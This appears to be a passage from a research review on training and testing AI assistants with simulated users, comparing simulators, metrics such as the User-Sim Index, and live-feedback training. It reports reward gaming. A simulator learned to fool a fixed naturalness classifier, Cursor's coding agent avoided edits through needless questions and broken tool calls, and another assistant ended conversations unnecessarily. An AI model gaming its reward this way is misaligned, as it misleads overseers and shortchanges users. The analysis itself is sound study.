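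Personas are meant to make simulated users differ from one another. Wang and colleagues gave their simulated users 85 profiles with nine attributes each. One profile describes a patient 55-year-old school counsellor who likes gardening and saves for retirement. They compared these users with the 146 people on planning trips, planning recipes, choosing gifts and learning skills. The people more often worked step by step, while the simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start, except when choosing gifts. The two groups also differed in language style and in how often they noticed that the assistant had made something up. Some of these differences could come from the set-up, because the people had 79 tasks and the simulated users only 22, and the people talked to a wider mix of assistants.

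A model given a persona prompt can also exaggerate the behaviour it is told to show. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on this "directive amplification". Liu and colleagues therefore derive each profile from a real conversation. One model acts out the profile, a second compares the result with the original conversation and rewrites the profile, and the cycle repeats. They then train the simulator on the real users' messages and reward it for sounding human, keeping to the profile and staying coherent.

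A learned simulator is a model fine-tuned on messages from real users. The best-known is UserLM-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Tarek Naous, Philippe Laban and colleagues introduced in 2025. They trained it on WildChat, a large collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, to predict the user's next message instead of the assistant's, given the conversation so far and a summary of the user's intent.

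This kind of training makes a model much better at predicting what people type. In the more recent experiments by Naous and colleagues, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model prompted to act as a user had a perplexity of 17.5 on real users' messages, roughly equivalent to choosing among 17 or 18 equally likely tokens at each step. A fine-tuned version had a perplexity of 4.1.

However, learned simulators do not reliably stay on task. When Gul and colleagues tested UserLM-8B, it conveyed 64% of the user's requirements on average, compared with 77 to 86% for the models role-playing users. It ended only 37.5% of its conversations by itself. More than half of its conversations failed a basic quality check because the simulator copied its brief word for word, repeated an earlier message or began answering as the assistant.

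### Four simulators from autumn 2026

Four papers from September and October 2026 try to improve on imitation. Three train the simulator with reinforcement learning. The fourth, by Naous and colleagues, uses only supervised fine-tuning, but teaches the simulator to rate the assistant as well as talk to it.

Gul and colleagues address the wandering directly. Their simulator, UserLM-2.0, begins as a model fine-tuned on WildChat and then earns a reward for each conversation:

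reward = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

Coverage is the share of the user's detailed requirements that the simulated messages mention. Naturalness is 1 if a small classifier rates the messages at least 50% likely to come from a real person, and 0 otherwise. Termination adds 0.2 for ending the conversation once every requirement has come up, and subtracts 0.2 for ending it too soon. Quality is 0 if the simulator makes one of UserLM-8B's typical mistakes, and 1 otherwise. A conversation that covers four of five requirements, passes the classifier and stops early scores 0.8 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.6. One that covers all five and stops correctly, but fails the classifier because its prose is too tidy, scores 1.2.

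The researchers retrain the classifier every 25 steps. When they kept it fixed, the simulator learned within 75 steps to fool it by writing longer messages over fewer turns. Only 11.3% of the resulting conversations passed the final test of naturalness, compared with 42.0% when they left out the naturalness reward and 71.8% for the full method. Using a language model to judge naturalness also did worse than using no naturalness reward.

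A conversation counts as valid if it passes the quality check, ends properly, covers at least 80% of the requirements and is classified as human by at least one of three detectors. UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best simulator released by other groups and 6.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol role-playing a user. Of the real conversations, 80.2% were valid.

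Gul and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning kept their simulator, UserLM-2.0, on task without making it less natural, but their figures are mixed. On the strictest detector, which they train separately to recognise each simulator, the average score fell from 25.3 to 9.4 during this stage, while real conversations scored 96.4. The score on a more general detector also fell. The overall pass rate held up because the simulator did better on Pangram, an off-the-shelf detector of AI text. UserLM-2.0 evidently has recognisable habits, and an assistant trained with it over thousands of conversations might adapt to them. The experiments don't test this, because they evaluate only the simulator.

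Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, want simulated users to make the same decisions as real ones. Their data come from customers chatting with businesses in a mobile app, where a conversation counts as a conversion if the customer leaves contact details. Before each message, the simulator writes a short rationale and a score for how committed the customer is. It earns rewards for using the correct format, for ending on the same score as the real customer, and for following a similar path to it:

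path reward = η · exp[−α (D + β |T* − T|) / T]

T and T* are the lengths of the real and simulated conversations, and α and β set how much differences reduce the reward. The factor η is below 1 if the simulated scores hardly change. D measures the distance between the two sequences of scores after stretching them to fit, so that a customer's slower pace alone doesn't increase it. If the real scores are 1, 2, 4 and the simulated ones are 1, 2, 2, 4, D is zero. The extra turn still lowers the reward slightly, to about 0.85 with α = 1, β = 0.5 and η = 1.

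Real customers left their details in 51.2% of conversations, and TRACER's 7-billion-parameter version did so in 50.5%. A simulator trained by imitation without reinforcement learning did so in 12.2%. General models playing the customer ranged from 5.8% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 79.7% for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, so they can be too reluctant or too compliant. In a test with 500 sessions, annotators compared a real conversation with a simulated one side by side. They picked the real one 49.5% of the time when TRACER played the customer, which is no better than guessing, and more than 98% of the time when a general model did.

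One weakness is that Claude 4.5 Sonnet assigned the commitment scores after reading each conversation in full, so it already knew the outcome. Chen and colleagues used TRACER to rank seven assistants, and the ranking closely matched one from human role-players (rank correlation 0.955). They leave training an assistant to future work. Like the car-selling program in the MTPO study, an assistant trained to raise conversions would be rewarded whether or not customers benefited.

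Phan and colleagues trained assistants with their simulator, MIMESIS. The simulator learns first from human conversations and then from ThoughtTrace, a dataset in which people reported why they sent each message and how they felt about each reply. It learns to write a private thought of this kind before each message. Reinforcement learning then trains it on many simulation tasks, each with its own reward, and on a customer-support task in which it must act out one of 13 awkward behaviours, such as hiding a criterion, gradually changing its requirements or failing to cooperate with clarifying questions. The reward for this task depends on whether the behaviour appears at suitable moments, sounds natural and fits the facts of the case. It penalises the simulator for describing the behaviour instead of showing it.

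Phan and colleagues used GRPO to train one agent with MIMESIS as the simulated user and another with GPT-5.5. They tested both agents in eight environments, three of them new, with nine simulated users that neither agent had encountered in training. The agent trained with MIMESIS did better with all nine, averaging 29.5 against the other agent's 26.1.

They then added coaching. After a conversation, another model reads the simulator's private thought and next message, then writes a note on how the agent could have replied better. A copy of the agent rereads the reply with the note, and training gives more weight to the words the copy now rates as more probable. This raised the average to 31.1. The agent gets no notes when it is in use, so it has to anticipate what the user is thinking. All nine test users were models, so we don't know whether people would notice the improvement.

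The simulator by Naous and colleagues also writes down private reactions, including a rating of the assistant from 1 to 5 and whether it followed the instructions. The paper calls these latent intrinsic feedback, because real users often keep such judgements to themselves. Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred the training examples from WildChat logs, so they are guesses, whereas the reactions in ThoughtTrace came from asking users. In 909 conversations about maths and writing, the simulator's ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.38 to 0.40, depending on its size, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for models of the same sizes that role-played users.

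Naous and colleagues trained a very small assistant, Qwen2.5-1.5B, using the simulator's average rating as the reward. On a benchmark that checks replies against a list of requirements, the share the assistant met rose from 28.8% to 41.4%. Training with a role-played simulator and a separate judge raised it to 39.8%, so most of the gain did not depend on which method was used. The clearer benefit is that dropping the judge cut computation by more than half. The benchmark uses a judge model to grade one reply at a time, so it does not show whether the assistant handles a whole conversation better. The reward also reflects predicted user satisfaction rather than the quality of the work.

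### The User-Sim Index

All these simulators need checking against people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) did the most thorough check on an existing benchmark in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, with three different people attempting each task. They also had 31 simulators play the customer in the same tasks. The agent was always GPT-5.2, and both the people and the simulators rated it afterwards.

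The researchers combine six scores, each out of 100, into the User-Sim Index. Four of them compare behaviour:

- **Communication style** covers features such as politeness and message length.
- **Information pattern** covers how much the user reveals in each turn.
- **Clarification** covers expressions of certainty and uncertainty.
- **Error reaction** covers emotion, accusations and changes of approach.

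The score for each feature is 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H), where M is the simulator's average and H is the human average. Short messages made up 29.0% of people's turns and 1.0% of GPT-4o's, which gives a score of about 7. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns and people in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of about 48.

The fifth score measures how far the agent's success rate with the simulator differs from its rate with people, averaged across five bands of task difficulty. The sixth compares ratings of the agent. The index is the plain average of all six scores.

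| User | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction | Outcomes | Ratings | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with each other | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 72.1 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.6 | 84.7 | 70.2 | 73.7 | 87.7 | 75.7 | 72.1 |
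| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.2 | 70.9 | 75.4 | 74.8 | 87.5 | 73.3 | 69.5 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 67.4 | 62.0 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 came closest to people, scoring 76.0 against their 92.7. GPT-4o-mini, the model behind CollabLLM's simulated user, did relatively well, though CollabLLM prompts it differently. Outside the GPT family, more capable models weren't reliably better at playing users.

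The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" and attribute it to simulated users being too cooperative. These users give all their information up front, tolerate mistakes and rarely express frustration.

This inflates the agent's measured success rate. Suppose a return requires an order number, and the agent asks for a missing one 60% of the time. A simulator that always includes the number never tests whether the agent asks, so the agent never fails. If half of real customers leave the number out, the agent succeeds with only 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80% of them.

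In training, such a user would leave the assistant little to ask about. CollabLLM's simulated user, which is vague at first, may cause the opposite problem by answering every question without getting annoyed, so that training understates how much questions burden people.

Phan and colleagues report a larger effect. In their τ-bench test, a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded 82 to 84% of the time when three frontier models played the user, compared with 63.6% with human users. Zhou and colleagues measured the same 63.6% with GPT-5.2 as the agent. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, part of the difference comes from the newer agent rather than easier users.

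The simulated ratings were also too favourable. GPT-5.1 overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale, and its overall score by 18%. It also gave higher ratings than people did for willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower ones for whether the agent had completed the task. Training on such ratings would give an assistant little signal that people find it robotic.

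τ-bench's own score didn't match people's judgements either. A program checks whether the final database is exactly as expected, and people thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that it failed. They judged 33% of the conversations that it passed as failures or only partial successes. Zhou and colleagues treat this mostly as a fault in the program, which can't credit a valid alternative or tell a correct refusal from a completed task. But a customer can't see the database and may believe a booking is right when it isn't, so some of the disagreement could be the customers' error.

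Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini a more realistic simulated user by prompting it with a persona based on their findings. In a test on 50 tasks, some of its habits became more human, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the outcomes matched those of real users less closely.

The human participants, mostly English speakers in the United States, were acting out a written brief with no money or holiday at stake, so real customers may be more impatient. The index also mostly counts words and patterns, and can't detect whether an angry phrase follows an actual mistake by the agent.

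### The range of user behaviour

A simulator could match people's average behaviour and still leave out many kinds of user. If half of users write two words and half write two paragraphs, a simulator that always writes one paragraph may match the average length fairly well without writing like any of them.

In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) measured how closely 24 simulators match real users. They took 5,000 WildChat conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, and had each simulator pursue the same goals. A language model described the user's behaviour in every conversation, including how they made requests, gave background and responded to the assistant. The researchers then sorted similar descriptions into 500 groups and compared how real and simulated users were spread across them.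 In a check, 15 annotators could pick out a description from a different group 86.7% of the time, so the groups seem meaningful.

The researchers summarise the gap between two distributions as a divergence, which is zero when they are identical. Two sets of real users differed by 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. On coding, the closest simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed from real users by 0.246, and no simulator came closer than 0.411 on writing. Gemini's coding messages were rarely terse or bluntly worded orders, and they included greetings and thanks that real users left out.

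Many simulators also shared the same faults. In 30% of the comparisons between two simulators, the divergence was below 0.10, much lower than between any simulator and people. Testing an assistant with several similar simulators is therefore less reassuring than it seems. Mixing dissimilar simulators helped somewhat. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation cut the divergence from people on coding to 0.226, and combining Gemini with UserLM-8B gave 0.401 on writing, slightly better than either alone.

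### The disagreement over learned simulators

UserLM-8B was built to write like a real user, but it scores 62.0 on the User-Sim Index, well below many models that role-play users. The other two studies rank it very differently. Results for HumanLM-opinion, a simulator trained to match users' goals, opinions and emotions, conflict even more.

| Simulator | User-Sim Index (higher is better) | Divergence, coding (lower is better) | Divergence, writing (lower is better) | Valid conversations (higher is better) |
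|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.7 | 0.028 | 0.020 | 80.2% |
| Best role-played model in each test | 76.0 | 0.246 | 0.466 | 6.7% |
| UserLM-8B | 62.0 | 0.349 | 0.411 | 13.0% |
| HumanLM-opinion | 46.9 | 0.247 | 0.531 | 0.2% |

The model's size explains little of this. Qwen2.5-7B is slightly smaller than UserLM-8B and scored 69.5 on the index with only a prompt. SFTUser-14B, a larger simulator trained much like UserLM-8B, conveyed even fewer of the user's requirements (61% against 64%). UserLM-2.0 also has 8 billion parameters but conveyed 88%, so a model of this size can stay on task with the right training. Phan and colleagues report that their 9-billion-parameter simulator beats frontier models on a version of the index.

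The task matters more. UserLM-8B learned from people who brought their own problems to ChatGPT, and its training summaries describe only a general intent, whereas a τ-bench customer has to keep track of names, order numbers and conditions from a detailed brief. When Gul and colleagues gave UserLM-8B a goal with a single requirement, half of its conversations were valid, compared with 35% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With seven requirements, it conveyed fewer than half of them and produced almost no valid conversations. On τ-bench, it sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent, and it put nearly twice as many names and numbers into each turn as people did. Zhou and colleagues blame the specialised simulators' weak instruction-following for agents' low success rates with them, and Gul and colleagues' results support that explanation.

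Their choice of measure also contributes. The index compares simulators with paid participants playing customers, while Mehri and colleagues compare them with WildChat users, whom UserLM-8B was trained to imitate. UserLM-8B could therefore write like a typical ChatGPT user and still lose points on the index for not writing like an airline customer. Mehri and colleagues warn that their test conversations overlap with its training data, so its good result on writing may partly reflect memorization. The index includes ratings, which UserLM-8B was not trained to give, but they make little difference. Even with the best rating score of any simulator in the published comparison, its index would rise only to about 64.

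The low score is therefore poor evidence against learned simulators in general, though it is a good reason not to use UserLM-8B for detailed customer-service tasks. Training a simulator to imitate people from the right setting might not be enough either. TRACER's first stage trained on customer-service logs, but its simulated customers left their details about a quarter as often as real ones until reinforcement learning corrected this. Zhou and colleagues did not train a simulator on their own participants because that would have contaminated the benchmark. They suggest collecting a separate set of human conversations to train one, and testing it on other users and tasks.

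## Whether training with simulated users helps real ones

The User-Sim Index and similar measures compare a simulator's messages with people's, but they don't show whether a more lifelike simulator produces a better assistant. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, by Joseph Suh and colleagues at UC Berkeley, tests this. The researchers trained the same small assistant with several simulators, then had people compare the resulting assistants.

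### An experiment that changes only the simulator

Every assistant started as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion parameters, and was trained with GRPO. In training, the assistant and a simulated user talked for up to five turns, a limit that covers 91% of WildChat conversations. Two judge models then read the whole conversation and a short summary of what the user wanted, and scored the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10. The average of the two scores was the reward. One training run used roughly 100,000 simulated conversations and took about three days on eight A100 processors.

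The simulators also shared a starting point, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Three of them were role-played:

- The basic role-player gets the summary and a prompt adapted from CollabLLM, and writes all of the user's messages.
- A second version uses the same prompt, but its opening message comes from a real conversation.
- A third version also varies the persona at random between conversations. The user may be impatient, type carelessly or drift into side questions.

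The fourth was a learned simulator, which the researchers fine-tuned on users' messages from about 269,000 WildChat conversations. It also starts from a real opening message, then generates the user's later messages and determines when the conversation ends.

For the human test, 283 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Each person saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side, picked the better one and explained the choice in at least 12 words. The conversation then continued from the chosen reply and lasted at least five turns in total. Participants compared three assistants in pairs: the untrained model, the one trained with the basic role-player and the one trained with the learned simulator.

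| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with basic role-player, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with learned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with learned simulator, against trained with basic role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Ties count as half a win. Training with the basic role-player produced no detectable gain in this study, though the interval is consistent with a small one. Training with the learned simulator produced a clear but moderate gain, since people still preferred the untrained model about 42% of the time. Participants often described the assistant trained with the learned simulator as natural and attentive to context, though some found its replies too long or literary. They liked the thoroughness of the assistant trained with the role-player but often found it stiff and full of bullet points.

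One assistant was trained with a learned simulator and the other with a role-played one, but only the learned simulator started from real messages. Either difference could affect how the assistants compare. The automated tests included two assistants that would separate these effects, but people didn't try them.

### Results on held-out conversations

WildBench is a benchmark of 1,024 real WildChat conversations that the researchers kept out of training. The assistant writes only the final reply in each conversation. Three judge models that were not used in training then check the reply against about 11 requirements written for that conversation.

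| Assistant's training | Requirements met | Win rate against untrained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – |
| Basic role-player | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-player with real opening messages | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-player with real openings and personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Learned simulator | 61.5% | 68.4% |

Real opening messages account for 3.0 points of the 7.9-point gap between the basic role-player and the learned simulator. The other 4.9 come from how the simulated user behaves afterwards. A developer with a log of first messages can therefore close more than a third of the gap without training a simulator. When Suh and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant, the simulators ranked in the same order.

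The benefit depended on the task. Compared with training with the basic role-player, training with the learned simulator raised the share of requirements met by 12.9 percentage points in creative writing, 11.8 in role-playing and 10.2 in editing. In maths and coding, the results of the two training methods did not differ significantly. Training with the learned simulator did not significantly change numerical accuracy or code correctness even compared with the untrained model.

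Suh and colleagues suggest that success on such tasks depends mostly on problem-solving, so a better simulated user helps little. Their reward is probably another reason, since the judges scored general helpfulness and no program checked answers or ran code. CollabLLM's reward included such checks, and its scores in maths and code rose a little.

Larger learned simulators produced better assistants. Assistants trained with the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter simulators beat the untrained model in 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% of comparisons, so nearly all the gain came from the increase from 14 to 32 billion. For the role-player with personas, the researchers also tried replacing Qwen2.5-14B with the newer Qwen3 models. The win rate was 61.3% with Qwen2.5-14B, 60.0% with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 63.3% with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3.

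The study's conclusion that scaling a role-player brings no significant gain is slightly too strong. The assistant trained with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 role-player beat the one trained with the 14-billion-parameter version in 53.3% of comparisons, with an interval that just excludes 50%. But the assistant trained with the larger role-player still lost to the one trained with the 14-billion-parameter learned simulator 57.4% of the time. The experiment didn't include a frontier model as a role-player, but the MIMESIS study did, and its agent trained with GPT-5.5 as the user also did worse than one trained with a much smaller learned simulator.

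### Why a predictable user is poor practice

An assistant can raise its score by adapting to the habits of one simulator. To check for this, Suh and colleagues tested every assistant with every simulator. They added a second learned simulator, fine-tuned on WildChat conversations from a different period, mostly with newer assistants. The scores below are judges' ratings, rescaled to 0–100.

| User in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with basic role-player | Trained with real openings | Trained with openings and personas | Trained with learned simulator |
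|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-player, real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-player, openings and personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Learned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second learned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Training with the basic role-player added 20.0 points when the assistant was tested with that same role-player, but only 12.0 when it was tested with the learned simulator. Training with the learned simulator added between 20 and 24 points with each of the five test users. The assistant trained this way also scored highest with every role-player, though it had not trained with any of them.

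This is probably because the user determines what happens after each reply, and role-played users are so cooperative and predictable that the assistant practises on a narrow set of conversations. When a real user sends a message unlike anything in training, the assistant tends to answer it badly, and the user's reaction to the bad answer is then even less familiar.

This adds up quickly. Suppose, as an invented example, that each turn has a 10% chance of moving the conversation into unfamiliar territory, and that it never returns. After five turns, 41% of conversations will be in unfamiliar territory. If more varied training reduces the chance to 2% per turn, about 10% will be.

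The turn-by-turn scores fit this explanation. Suh and colleagues compared two assistants, one trained with the learned simulator and one trained with the role-player that used real openings. When that role-player was the user, the gap between them stayed about the same as conversations got longer. When the learned simulator was the user, both assistants did worse in later turns, and the one trained with the role-player declined faster. With people, the assistant trained with the learned simulator also tended to win more often in later turns, though the samples for each turn were small.

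The role-players also almost never ended a conversation, so users rarely leave during the assistant's training. Simulators that matched people in when they stopped, how long their messages were and what they meant tended to produce better assistants, but matching people's capitalisation or average word length made no such difference. So prompting a role-player to write in lower case may make it look more human without improving the assistant trained with it.

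### The conflict with CollabLLM's study

CollabLLM also used a role-played simulator for training, yet people who wrote with the trained model rated their documents higher and finished sooner. The basic role-player in the Berkeley experiment used CollabLLM's prompt, so the prompt's wording is unlikely to explain the different results, but the studies differ in many other ways.

| | Wu and colleagues | Suh and colleagues |
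|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B |
| Simulated user | GPT-4o-mini, shown a finished solution | Qwen2.5-14B, given a short summary of the goal |
| Training tasks | Articles, code and maths | General requests from WildChat |
| Reward | Task score, length penalty and interactivity rating | Helpfulness rating |
| Examples to imitate first | Replies by GPT-4o | None |
| Human test | One assistant per person, at least eight turns | Two assistants side by side, at least five turns |
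| Measures | Ratings from 1 to 10, and time spent | Preferred reply at each turn |

The two results may conflict less than they seem to. CollabLLM improved average document quality over the best baseline by only 0.12 points on a ten-point scale, and the Berkeley interval is consistent with a small benefit. CollabLLM's time saving is harder to reconcile with a result of no gain, but the Berkeley study can't test for a time saving because two assistants took part in every conversation.

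The side-by-side method also puts an assistant that asks questions at a disadvantage. As with next-turn ratings, participants chose between two replies before seeing what either would lead to. Suppose one assistant asks who a blog post is for, while the other offers a draft. The question can help only if the participant picks it, and then both assistants can use the answer. An assistant could therefore do poorly in this test and still save people time in ordinary use. For the same reason, the learned simulator's 58.1% is good evidence of better individual replies but weak evidence of better collaboration.

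The rewards may also have encouraged different behaviour. Thorough, tidy drafts are a natural way to score well with judges who rate only helpfulness, as the Berkeley judges did, and participants noticed such drafts from the assistant trained with the role-player. The simulated users also had different information. GPT-4o-mini could consult the finished article when the assistant asked about tone or content, while the Berkeley role-player had only a short summary and had to make up the details, so asking it a good question gave the assistant less useful information.

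Finally, some of the benefit that people noticed may have come from GPT-4o's example replies. The study did not include a comparison with a Llama model trained on such replies without the multiturn-aware reward. The rating method and these examples seem to be the strongest explanations for the conflict. The difference in model size seems less important, although the evidence for that covers only models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters.

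One experiment could settle most of this. Researchers would train four assistants from the same base model, one for each combination of simulator (role-played or learned) and reward (CollabLLM's or the helpfulness rating). None would be trained to imitate GPT-4o. Each participant would then use one assistant for a whole task, and independent readers would grade the resulting documents.

If the role-played simulator helped only with CollabLLM's reward, the reward would explain the conflict. If it helped with both rewards, the side-by-side method probably failed to detect a real gain. If it helped with neither reward, CollabLLM's advantage probably came from GPT-4o's examples. The training tasks would need finished documents as references, because CollabLLM's task score depends on them.

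### Training on recorded conversations

Developers can also train on real conversations without a simulator. Suh and colleagues tried a simple version of this, in which the assistant wrote the next reply at each point in a recorded conversation and the same judges scored that reply alone.

On WildBench, the assistant trained on recordings tied with the one trained with the learned simulator, winning 49.3% of comparisons, and beat all three trained with role-players. The benchmark suits this method because it tests what the training practised, a single reply to a real conversation. When the two leading assistants held whole conversations with simulated users, the one trained with the learned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher. No people tried the assistant trained on recordings. The WildBench result still raises doubts about conversation-level training, since a next-turn reward on real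 messages did better there than a whole-conversation reward with any of the role-played users.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, also use what the user said next. They had GPT-4o classify the messages in WildChat and found that 26.5% of all messages, or about 36% of follow-ups, retry an earlier request with some feedback. Only 1.25% of all messages express praise or satisfaction. Naous and colleagues had Gemini label a filtered version of the same log and found criticism in just 14% of follow-ups, so much of the feedback in the first count is probably extra detail rather than complaint.

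In one of the methods that Jin and colleagues tested, the assistant rewrites its earlier reply in light of the user's follow-up. A reward model discards rewrites that aren't an improvement, and DPO trains the assistant to prefer the remaining rewrites to the original replies. In the other method, which doesn't need a follow-up, the assistant writes 64 replies to a request, and a reward model picks the best and worst for that user, based on a summary of preferences in the user's past conversations.

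Both methods greatly improved Llama-3.1-8B. Before training, a judge model preferred its replies to ChatGPT's original ones 32.5% of the time. Training on the rewrites raised this to 52.0%, and the method with personal summaries raised it to 51.3%. But training on replies that the model had rewritten without the user's feedback alone raised it to 46.3%, so the feedback itself added 5.7 points of the first method's 19.5-point gain. Ten people also judged 50 replies each from other people's conversations, and they preferred the two trained models to the original Llama 72.6% and 74.0% of the time.

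This approach needs a large and varied log. Data from 1,268 people worked better than the same amount from 10 people. The log also needs filtering, because some users give contradictory or harmful feedback. Without filtering, the gain from rewriting shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5. Jin and colleagues found no public log of real people discussing difficult reasoning problems, so they simulated the users for their maths experiments.

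Recorded conversations also provide little evidence about replies that nobody tried, such as a question that no assistant asked. Rewriting replies can even teach the model to guess when it should ask. Suppose the man with the Saturday speech receives a wedding speech and replies that the speech is for his boss's retirement. The model then rewrites its first reply as a retirement speech and is trained to give that speech in response to his original vague request. It learns to guess "retirement" when it had no way of knowing. Rewriting works much better for general preferences, such as a wish for shorter replies or more examples.

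Another mismatch is that the users were reacting to ChatGPT's replies, which Jin and colleagues replaced with new ones from Llama, using the surrounding conversation as a guide. A user's complaint may therefore refer to a fault that the new reply doesn't have. Jin and colleagues expect major gains from learning continuously from a deployed model's own conversations, but they did not test this.

### Learning from people in live products

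A company whose product is in daily use can test new behaviour on real people. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, does this with its coding agent. The company releases a version of the agent, turns users' responses into a reward and uses that reward to train the next version. According to a summary on daily.dev, a new version comes out every five hours.

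Cursor's own A/B test, which gave different users different versions, showed modest benefits. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Daily Dose of DS, a data science site, also reports these figures and says Cursor used real people because the person overseeing the agent is hard to simulate, though the computer is easy. The test supports learning from live use but doesn't compare it with training on a good simulator.

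The agent exploited its reward even with real users. According to the daily.dev summary, it learned to put off edits by asking unnecessary clarifying questions, presumably because users can't reject an edit that it hasn't made. It also produced broken tool calls to avoid negative rewards. An agent can therefore learn to ask too many questions from real feedback as well as from a patient simulated user.

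In two other live tests, training increased the user response that the company chose to reward, but neither result shows that people got more of what they came for. *AIGQ* (2026) suggests search queries on the shopping site Taobao. In a ten-day test, daily training on users' clicks raised the share of suggestions that people clicked. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a chat assistant to earn "Love" reactions and tested each version on at least a million prompts. The reactions increased and the assistant's tone became bubblier, but the most strongly trained version also began ending conversations unnecessarily.

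Few developers have enough traffic to train on live users. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain write in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Cursor's code-completion feature alone handles over 400 million requests a day. Simulation is also safer than live training and lets developers replay a conversation.

### Tests before release

The easiest check is to test the trained assistant with simulators that weren't used in its training, including at least one learned simulator. If the gain from training drops sharply, it may not carry over to real users. In the Berkeley experiment, the assistant trained with the basic role-player kept only 60% of its gain when tested with the learned simulator.

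But a gain that survives this check may still make little difference to real users. With the learned simulator, that assistant still scored 12 points higher than the untrained model, but the human study detected no improvement. The scores in the cross-simulator table apparently come from the same two judge models that supplied the training reward, so the assistant may have learned to produce what those judges score highly. A developer should therefore change the judges along with the simulated user.

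Held-out real conversations are a useful second check. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the learned simulator beat the same two assistants it beat in the human study. The held-out conversations should come from people who don't appear in the training data, because a person's habits recur between conversations. Suh and colleagues split their own data by user for this reason.

However, a test of a single reply will undervalue a good clarifying question, because a question satisfies few items on a list of requirements. Evaluators can avoid this by starting from a real conversation and letting a learned simulator continue it for a turn or two. Suh and colleagues propose doing the same in training, because the simulator's errors have less time to build up in a short continuation. But a short continuation also misses benefits that take longer to appear.

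Trials with people can be fairly small if the method is sensitive enough. The Berkeley study used a little over 90 people for each pair of assistants. Judging from its intervals, a trial would need roughly 110 to 140 people per pair to have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%. Trials in which separate groups rate each assistant need many more people. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, a trial would need about 1,570 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting a gain of 0.12 points.

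Very small trials can still find large effects and obvious complaints. *CollabBench* (2026) had 15 people complete tasks in a simulated household with three versions of Qwen2.5-7B. Both versions trained to collaborate needed significantly fewer steps than the original. One of the two was trained without a reward for emotional tone, and participants described it as efficient but cold.

A trial of an assistant meant to ask better questions should have each participant use one version for an entire task, preferably a task of their own. Participants in both the Berkeley and CollabLLM studies answered questions about their topic before they started. A more realistic trial would skip that preparation, let people stop whenever they liked, and record how long they took and whether they used the result.

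## When collaboration and user satisfaction conflict

User satisfaction depends on when it is measured. It can mean a rating of one reply, a rating of the finished conversation, or the user's view once they know the results.

Suppose the man with the Saturday speech asks for fifteen minutes, although the invitation he pastes in allows three. One assistant writes the long speech at once. Another asks for stories about his boss, builds a fifteen-minute speech around them and tells him it is wonderful. A third points out the limit and helps him choose one story. On Saturday, the host stops every speaker after three minutes. With invented numbers, his ratings out of 5 might look like this:

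| Assistant | First reply | Whole conversation | After the party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the long speech at once | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Asks for stories, writes a long speech and praises it | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Points out the limit and writes a short speech | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The instant speech impresses the user until he notices that little of it is about his boss. He enjoys working on the stories most, but later regrets it most, because the host cuts him off before he reaches the good ones. A different assistant does best in each column, so when the user is asked affects which behaviour training reinforces.

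Some ratings come from people who compare single replies, while CollabLLM's 17.6% gain in satisfaction comes from ratings at the end of a session. Cursor's record of which edits stay in the code is closer to a measure of what users think later, though an edit can also stay because nobody has noticed what is wrong with it.

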